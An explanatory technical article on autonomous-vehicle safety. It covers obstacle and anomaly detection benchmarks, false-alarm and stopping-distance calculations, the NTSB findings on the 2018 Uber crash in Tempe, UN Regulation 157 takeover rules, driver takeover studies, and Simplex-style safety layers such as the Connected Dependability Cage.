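Another approach is to train the network on examples of unfamiliar objects. Developers paste objects from other photographs into street scenes, or add separate images of such objects, and train the network to be uncertain about them. Chan and colleagues' maximised entropy method works this way and led both of their tracks in 2021. The approach depends on the training objects resembling what the car will meet. Pasted objects also have artificial edges, which a network may learn to recognise instead of the objects themselves, so results on pasted images can mislead. In the Fishyscapes tests, one method, which measured how unusual the network's internal features were, reached an AP of 62.1% on the pasted objects but only 4.3% on the real ones.

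Mask-based networks propose a set of regions, or masks, and give each one a class, rather than classifying each pixel separately. A method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives a high anomaly score to any area that the network doesn't assign to a known class. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) applied RbA and other scores to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In one of their scenes, the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. This approach has difficulty detecting an unknown object when the network confidently assigns it to a known class.

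### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods train a second network to redraw the street from the segmentation network's labels. If the first network labels a mattress as road, the second draws road there, and comparing the drawing with the photograph reveals the mattress. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) uses a variant called inpainting, in which a network fills in erased patches of road from their surroundings, so that an obstacle in an erased patch should disappear. These methods can miss an object that looks like asphalt and raise false alarms at road markings or repairs that the network fails to redraw.

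Chan and colleagues' results on RoadObstacle21 depend heavily on the choice of metric. In the last two columns, an obstacle counts as missed unless the detector's output overlaps it by more than half, and the same threshold determines which detected regions count as false.

| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Missed obstacles (of 388) | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 326 | 1,503 |
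| Redrawing the image | 37.2% | 4.7% | 334 | 773 |
| Inpainting the road | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 586 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 177 | 158 |

Maximised entropy has by far the best pixel scores but misses 46% of the obstacles. A looser test may be fairer, because a car doesn't need to outline half of an object before it brakes. With a required overlap of 25%, the method still misses 136 obstacles (35%). Inpainting finds more of them but produces nearly four times as many false regions.

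### Geometry without classes

A car can also look for anything that sticks up from the road. The stereo method of Pinggera and colleagues divides the image into small patches and fits two surfaces to each, one roughly parallel to the road and one closer to upright. It calculates how the patch would shift between the left and right images for each surface. If the upright surface matches the images sufficiently better, the method reports an obstacle. It needs no training examples but relies on visible texture, and it failed to find a low piece of square timber. At the setting highlighted in the paper, it covered about 40% of obstacle area, averaged over objects, with three false detection boxes per frame.

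Lidar systems often remove the points on the ground and group the rest into objects. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that this step is sensitive to its settings and misses many small objects.

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. A laser return from a cell raises its probability, and a beam that passes through lowers it. The planner can avoid an occupied cell without knowing what is in it. The grid can miss objects flatter than a cell, and a pothole has nothing above the road to detect. A plastic bag and a concrete block of the same size may fill the same cells, so occupancy alone does not show whether the car can drive over the object.

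### Recent results and lidar datasets

Camera scores have risen a lot since 2021. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.06% on the real Fishyscapes images. Some of the apparent progress comes from differences between the tests, since its results table gives plain softmax an AP of 40.3%, compared with 1.8% in the original paper. On RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists OoDDINO at 95.2% AP and RbA at 90.3%.

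Newer methods also use models trained on both images and text. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that needs no retraining and reports an AuPRC of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Methods trained on outliers still have the best overall results in its comparison. Object-level scores remain lower. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 70.1% on RoadObstacle21, slightly above the 69.8% of the method it builds on. F1 accounts for both missed objects and falsely flagged regions, so a detector that missed 30% of obstacles and was wrong in 30% of its detections would score 70%.

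*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that the older benchmarks have too little variety in weather and surroundings. Tests on lidar datasets have revealed a larger problem, which is that current methods detect unfamiliar objects poorly in laser scans. To build one of these datasets, STU, Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic, and added a few objects they came across on public roads. Annotators marked the laser points on each unfamiliar object. A scan contains about 100,000 points, and often only a few dozen belong to the object. The best AP on STU was 5.2%, from a method that runs three networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar object. Its FPR95 was 58%. RbA, which did so well with cameras, had an FPR95 of 100%.

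*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) describes STU's scenes as too simple and its anomalies as too few. It introduces LIDO, a detector that models the internal features that known classes produce and looks for points that don't fit. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,661 new lidar frames, recorded in clear and cloudy weather, rain, snow and darkness, and tests LIDO and other detectors on 3,759 of them. The unfamiliar objects included ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. LIDO had the lowest FPR95, at 32.7%, with an AP of 4.4%. RbA combined with another network had the highest AP, at 12.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. Its highest-ranked points were correct more often than LIDO's, but it ranked some unfamiliar points so low that catching 95% of them meant flagging practically every point.

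Yan and colleagues then set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar points in validation data, and relabelled every point that scored above it as unknown. LIDO's average score for recognising known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, because many ordinary points also scored above the threshold. A car using this setting would find more unfamiliar objects but recognise less of the ordinary traffic around it.

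### False alarms per hour

A pixel error doesn't always cause a false alarm. OoDDINO's false-positive rate of 0.06% would amount to roughly 1,000 wrongly flagged pixels in each Lost and Found image. Software can discard these pixels if they are scattered, but it could mistake a single patch of 1,000 for an obstacle.

Suppose a detector, after filtering its output, reports a false obstacle in only 1 of 10,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour and raises 3.6 false alarms, about one every 17 minutes. If the car meets a dangerous unfamiliar object once in 100 hours of driving (an invented figure), it will raise 360 false alarms for every real one. A remote operator who answered each alarm would soon expect the next to be false.

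The car can reduce false alarms by waiting until a detection persists, but a shadow that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If 3.6 false detections begin each hour and half of them persist into each new frame, requiring two detections in a row still leaves 1.8 false alarms an hour and delays real alarms by 0.1 seconds. Requiring five in a row leaves about 0.2 an hour but delays real alarms by 0.4 seconds. If errors in successive frames were independent, the two-frame rule would leave only about one false alarm in 2,800 hours.

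Detections of real objects can flicker too. If a detector finds a real object in 80% of frames, independently each time, it has only a 33% chance of finding it in all of five consecutive frames. Requiring detections in at least three of the five frames instead raises the chance to 94%.

An occupancy grid accumulates evidence more gradually. Suppose a cell starts with a 1% chance of being occupied, and a laser return is seven times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. Each return multiplies the odds by seven, so the probability rises to 7%, 33%, 78% and then 96%. If the car acts only above 90%, it needs four scans. At 10 scans a second, the fourth comes 0.3 seconds after the first. The calculation assumes that errors are independent between scans, so repeated reflections from spray could make the car detect an obstacle that isn't there.

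Rai and colleagues measured consistency on video by checking which obstacle pixels a detector covers in every frame of a sequence, with a correction for false alarms in the background. On Lost and Found, their version of the video segmentation model SAM 2 scored 54.2%, and a single-frame method that uses only the largest raw class value scored 52.1%. The video model had a much better FPR95 (6.2% compared with 36.1%) but a much worse object-level F1 (14.7% compared with 44.3%). Using several frames therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will separate obstacles cleanly from the road.

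### The distance needed to stop

A delay matters because the car keeps moving. At speed v, with reaction time t and constant braking a, the stopping distance is:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h) that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop: 14.5 metres while reacting and 105.1 metres while braking. The five-frame rule adds almost 12 metres. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² shortens the 120 metres to about 67, but it requires a dry enough road and risks a rear-end collision if the driver behind doesn't react in time.

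Pinggera and colleagues report finding obstacles as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 metres. With the same reaction time and 4 m/s² of braking, a car that first detects an object at 20 metres can stop in time from up to about 39 km/h. If it detects the object at 50 metres, it can stop from about 65 km/h. STU contains labelled objects up to 150 metres away, but its benchmark scores only those within 50 metres, because one of its main training datasets has no labels beyond that. The benchmark also ignores objects with fewer than five laser points, which excludes many of the hardest cases.

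Much of the gap comes from the sensors. In the Lost and Found camera, a 5 cm object is nearly six pixels high at 20 metres but less than one pixel high at 120. Stereo distance estimates also get worse with range: an error of one pixel in matching the two images changes the estimate by about 0.8 metres at 20 metres and by about 30 metres at 120. For a lidar with beams 0.35 degrees apart, the vertical spacing between neighbouring beams grows from 12 cm at 20 metres to 73 cm at 120, so a small box can lie between two beams. A mattress or a large crate may still be detectable at 120 metres, but results for small objects at 20 metres are weak evidence of how well a system would detect them at freeway speeds.

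### Unfamiliar and dangerous objects

A car can detect every unfamiliar object in time and still respond badly. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists "random non-hazards" as one category of objects in the Lost and Found dataset. A flat sheet of cardboard may be new to the network but safe to drive over, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end collision.

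Familiar objects can be as dangerous as unfamiliar ones. Fishyscapes excludes children because they are not anomalies, so a detector that ignored a child in the road would lose no points. Yan and colleagues get closer to measuring danger by labelling unfamiliar objects as outliers only when they are on or right beside the drivable surface, so a bin on the far side of the pavement doesn't count. Their rule still doesn't distinguish an empty box from a full one. Searching for unfamiliar objects also wouldn't reveal that ordinary cones have closed a freeway lane, or that a familiar sign's surroundings change its meaning.

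Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee. None of these scores measures whether the car should brake, steer round an object or pass over it, and guaranteeing that the car won't hit an obstacle the detector missed would need a separate safety layer.

Braking gently at first could make false alarms less disruptive. Slowing from 29 to 20 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 120 to 60 metres and gives the sensors more time to identify the object. But slowing at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes about 110 metres. Including half a second to react and the remaining 60 metres to stop, the car would need its first warning about 185 metres before the object, further away than any labelled anomaly in STU.

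## Handing control to a person in the car (Uber in Tempe, 2018)

Detecting an obstacle early prevents a crash only if the car then responds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman walking across the road about 107 metres ahead. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at a moderate 4 m/s² stops in about 59 metres. The Uber vehicle did not brake for her. It hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber had relied on an operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, and the operator was looking down towards her phone.

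The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar unit, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped beforehand. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, where there was no crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had working streetlights.

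### The last six seconds

The table combines the ADS data with the camera recordings of the operator. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
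| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer round her to the right |
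| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | ADS recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to the woman.

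### How the car lost her path

Uber's software had to classify an object to predict where it would go. It gave each vehicle or bicycle a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane, and combined that goal with the object's past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new, so it had no record of movement from which to calculate a path.

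The software therefore treated the woman as stationary after most changes of class. When a class lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the Volvo's lane, so the planner continued as normal. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have helped at once, because Uber had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

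Predicting the woman's path from her movement alone would not have required classifying her. Assuming she was walking at 1.5 m/s, a straight-line prediction made when she entered the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had her travel another 5.9 metres by the time the car arrived. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so the prediction would have put her 1.7 metres inside the Volvo's lane.

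Uber's software labeled objects it could not identify as "other." It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so the car was less cautious when it was uncertain what an object was.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber tested the software on a crash it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how well the software would handle other crossings.

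### One second without braking

The ADS recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature called action suppression then stopped it from braking for one second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

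When the danger remained after the pause, the car braked if doing so within the two limits could still prevent the crash. If braking couldn't prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make the collision less severe. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

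Even without the pause, Uber's braking limits would have prevented the car from stopping in time. Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Stopping in that distance requires steady braking of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could brake at 9.0 m/s² on this road, but Uber limited it to 7 m/s². The limit on jerk, which is how quickly braking builds up, was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it had started braking immediately within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same rough calculation gives an impact speed in the low twenties.

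Uber later removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A false alarm at 45 mph could have worse consequences.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

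### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Video showed that this operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data didn't support this.

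An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The woman was in clear view when the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same point, so this underestimates the time available. Full braking from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, which left 53 metres, or roughly 2.6 seconds, to notice her and react.

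Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had switched from two people per car to one the previous autumn, so she had no colleague beside her to notice her using the phone. Supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars, but their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had reason to expect the problem.

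The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to respond. An event earlier in the trip suggests that she could have stopped the car if the alert had come sooner. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the ADS was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the radar first detected the woman, the same response time would have left 2.6 seconds before impact, enough for full braking to stop the car. But one routine handover is weak evidence of how the operator would have responded in an emergency.

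### Takeover requests under UN Regulation 157

The Tempe operator was supposed to watch the road throughout, so Uber's design did not depend on warning her. A Level 3 driver may look away, so the car has to signal when the driver must take over. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for this signal, which it calls a transition demand. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. The original version took effect in January 2021 and applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. An amended version raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). It took effect in January 2023.

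For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue a transition demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. It also issues one when a system fails or when the driver has left the seat, unfastened the belt or become unresponsive.

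The automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Under a UNECE amendment, the car must immediately suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays, and its warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may begin sooner after a severe failure. The ten-second minimum is two seconds longer than the 8.0 seconds that the UMass and Nissan prototype needed to transfer control.

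If nobody responds, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 200 metres before stopping from 60 km/h, and about 520 metres from 130 km/h. The car can allow that much space before a motorway exit because the exit is on its map. If a mattress lands on the road 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in 2.8 seconds, before the ten-second wait ends.

The regulation therefore doesn't rely on the driver in an emergency. If braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent an imminent collision, the car itself must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary, to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's design, by contrast, held back hard braking when the danger was greatest and relied on a person who had received no warning.

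### Level 3 cars withdrawn in 2026

BMW and Mercedes have dropped the two best-known Level 3 systems in Europe from their flagship models. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW planned to drop it with the revised 7 Series in late April 2026. Mercedes had already removed Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that Drive Pilot dated from 2022 and was approved for speeds of up to 95 km/h from the end of 2024. Stellantis has made a similar retreat, according to Carscoops. Honda and several Chinese carmakers have also developed Level 3 systems.

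BMW and Mercedes withdrew their systems mainly for commercial reasons. BMW cited weak demand and limited benefit to customers, and Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, lists high costs, limited usability and changes of supplier at Mercedes. The withdrawals are therefore not evidence that drivers responded badly to takeover requests.

With the replacement systems, the driver has to supervise again. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW Level 2 system that costs a fraction of the old one's price and allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the old system's limit. The driver's role is closer to the Tempe operator's than to a Level 3 driver's.

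### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually study takeovers in driving simulators, where they can give every participant the same hazard and the same warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other studies measure until the driver's hands touch the wheel, which can happen before the driver understands the situation, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

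The mean takeover time across 520 cases from earlier studies was 2.72 seconds. The studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers presumably varied even more. In reports from four vehicle manufacturers, 1,143 takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, so their times would be a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

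The slowest drivers matter more than the average. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and they report an experiment in which drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread (σ) of 0.5, both invented figures. With seven seconds of warning, a common choice in experiments, drivers must take over within three seconds to have four left, and 36% would fail. With ten seconds, 4% would fail, and those drivers would still need the car to slow down or stop for them.

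The delay also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024) combined 42 papers and found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time. Tasks that also occupy the hands lengthen it more, so typing a message should be worse than watching a video on a mounted screen. Most experiments give each participant a single task, but people in real cars switch between several. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 people in a simulator and found that task variety and frequent switching both affected how well they took over. The driver's working memory matters too. In *Highly automated driving*, it was the strongest predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision.

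A fast takeover can still be a bad one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* combined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The quicker response may not be the cause, since a more dangerous situation could make drivers both respond faster and crash more often. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a handover by how soon the driver first moves the wheel. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that in many real Level 2 interventions the car makes no request, so there is no starting signal from which to measure takeover time. Tempe was a case of this kind, and a study that begins with an alarm cannot measure how long a person takes to notice a failure the car does not signal.

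### Driver monitoring and longer warnings

Relying on people in emergencies is hardest to justify when they are supervising automation, because more reliable automation gives them less reason to pay attention. The NTSB found the same inattention and overreliance in two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation and workload as mixed.

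Driver monitoring addresses part of this problem. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The operator in Tempe last looked away from the road six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact. Full braking had to begin about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop the car. She would therefore have had 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, less than the average takeover time in the 520 cases. Monitoring would probably have helped more by exposing her phone use earlier in the trip. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

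A camera can measure where a driver is looking more easily than whether they understand what they see. Drivers of Level 3 cars are allowed to look away from the road, so Regulation 157 requires the system to check instead that they are in the seat, belted and responsive. A driver may pass all these checks and still not know what is happening on the road.

Longer warnings have clearer support. In the 51-study analysis, each additional second of warning lengthened takeover time by only 1.8%. For a driver who takes 2.7 seconds, extending the warning from seven seconds to ten would add about 0.15 seconds to the takeover, leaving almost all of the extra time to understand the situation and respond. But Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and one study they cite found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. They recommend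 adapting the warning to the driver and the situation, although the car would then have to predict how long the driver will need.

The software can warn the operator only after it recognises a danger, which in Tempe happened 1.2 seconds before impact. The repeated changes of class could have served as an earlier sign that the software couldn't identify what was ahead. If the car had started braking at a gentle 2 m/s² when the class began to switch back and forth, 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the crossing point about 0.9 seconds later, at 24 mph instead of 39. In that extra time the woman, walking at 1.5 m/s, would have moved another 1.4 metres. She might have cleared the car, and if not, the collision would have been less severe. But a car that followed this rule would also slow down whenever the label on a harmless roadside object flickered, which is the kind of false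 alarm that had worried Uber.

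## A safety layer that overrules the planner

In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. In a car with a safety layer, engineers decide the priority in advance. The planner drives while a separate checker monitors it, and if a collision is imminent, the checker's braking command overrides the planner.

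Most such designs derive from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. They only have to verify the safe controller and the switch, so the high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

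In a classic Simplex system, the safe controller can do the whole job by itself, such as keeping an aircraft stable. But *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody had built a simple controller that could do everything a car needs without copying most of the existing driving software. The backup controller in a car therefore usually only stops the car.

### A switch rule for braking

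Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 5 metres before the brakes engage and another 10 while braking, so the checker must trigger braking when the free space ahead falls to 15 metres. If it waits until 10 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

A real checker needs a larger margin. If it runs ten times a second, the free space can shrink by a metre between checks, which raises the threshold to 16 metres. The rule also holds only for a stationary obstacle. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s would cover 12.5 metres in the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop, so the checker would have to act at 27.5 metres.

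The braking figure matters just as much. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the threshold rises from 15 to 25 metres. A single rule for all weather must use 25, so on dry days the car will brake while the planner still has 10 metres to deal with the obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the general limit: a Simplex system can let the complex controller operate only within a certified region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller can always recover. The paper's software, for mobile robots, calculates that region for the current conditions and chooses among several safe controllers. An alternative to switching is a safety filter, which uses optimisation to correct the planner's commands, but Jäger and colleagues note that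 filters can introduce chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have combined an onboard checker with a remote operator in a system called the Connected Dependability Cage. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its use in a parcel-delivery van.

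The cage checks that the van is not about to hit a static obstacle and that its camera images are usable. For the first check, it uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone along the direction of travel, then counts the lidar points inside that zone. If the count exceeds a set threshold, the cage registers an obstacle, whatever its class, so it treats a mattress the same as a car. For the second check, it measures the sharpness of the images, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the control centre.

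A component called mode control then sets the driving mode. According to *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023), its inputs are the speed, the steering angle, the results of both checks and any requests from the control centre.

| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | ADS | ADS |
| Limited autonomous driving | ADS, with a smaller safety distance | ADS and remote operator |
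| Remote manual driving | Remote operator | Remote operator |
| Emergency stop | Nobody | Remote operator |

The cage can stop the van by itself, but only the operator can release it. Suppose the safe zone is 3.0 metres wide in full autonomous mode and 2.5 metres wide in limited mode, and rubbish bins leave a gap of 2.8 metres in a narrow street (invented figures). The van would fit through the gap, but the cage stops it because the gap is narrower than the safe zone in full autonomous mode. The operator checks the camera images, switches to limited mode and watches the van drive through, ready to stop it. Once past the bins, the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, and the operator has to confirm that the problem is over. If the obstacle is a child playing in the road, the operator waits until the child has left, then restores full autonomy without using limited mode. If leaves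 cover the camera, someone has to go to the van and remove them.

In the limited mode, the operator can reduce the checker's margin so that it is no longer too cautious for narrow streets. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's choice of settings limits how much safety the system can assure. An operator who misjudges a gap on a video screen removes some of the protection when the van is closest to an obstacle.

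Mode control is a state machine, a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them. This makes it suitable for model checking, in which software searches every state the system can reach for one that breaks a requirement. Model checking can prove that the switching logic meets its requirements, but not that the lidar will detect an obstacle or that the safe zone is large enough. The proof also assumes that delays inside the van and on the link to the control centre are negligible.

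### Tests with a model car and a van

The team ran the first tests in a laboratory with a 1:8 scale model car on a track of one-metre mats. The car followed an eight-step delivery route. It collected a parcel and a postman, drove round a pedestrian zone while he delivered on foot, and met him again. On the way it faced an obstacle that narrowed the road, a person playing with a ball, and a blocked camera. The cage triggered an emergency stop each time. The remote operator resolved the first two problems and asked the postman to clear the camera lens.

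The next tests moved from the model to PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle, on a test track in Brunswick. Sunlight and the larger number of lidar units produced ghost points, which the cage could have mistaken for obstacles. The team therefore removed points by height and grouped the rest into clusters, although such filtering can also remove low obstacles. The team also had to adjust the safe zone after measuring how PLUTO handled.

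PLUTO then drove towards a static object at speeds from 5 to 20 m/s. Aniculaesei and colleagues report that, after these adjustments, the cage detected the object and requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". If this means the request came when the vehicle was 1 m from the object, it was far too late. Even with no delay, stopping within a metre would take 12.5 m/s² of braking from 5 m/s and 200 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the Volvo in Tempe could manage only 9.0 m/s². The figure may instead refer to the gap left after the vehicle stopped, but the article doesn't give the stopping distances needed to check.

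In the camera test, someone put a translucent bag over the lens, and the cage detected the obstruction. The article doesn't report how many runs, missed obstacles or false alarms there were in any of these tests. The tests show that the parts can work together, including the handovers between van and operator, but not how often they would fail on a delivery round. A larger evaluation with more kinds of moving obstacle is still to come.

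### Comparing perception systems and detecting anomalies

In the parcel van, the cage checks the whole driving system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to perception, with two new monitors.

The Function Monitor compares the objects that several neural networks report inside the safe zone. If the networks disagree too much about an object's class, distance or size, the system is meant to exclude those that differ from the majority and combine the rest. The team tested it on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with a picture of a car fixed to a box in the vehicle's path. The camera network reported a truck, while the lidar network assigned the object no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

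This test had only two networks, so when they disagreed, the monitor could detect that at least one was wrong but not which. With three networks, it could outvote a faulty one, provided the other two didn't make the same mistake.

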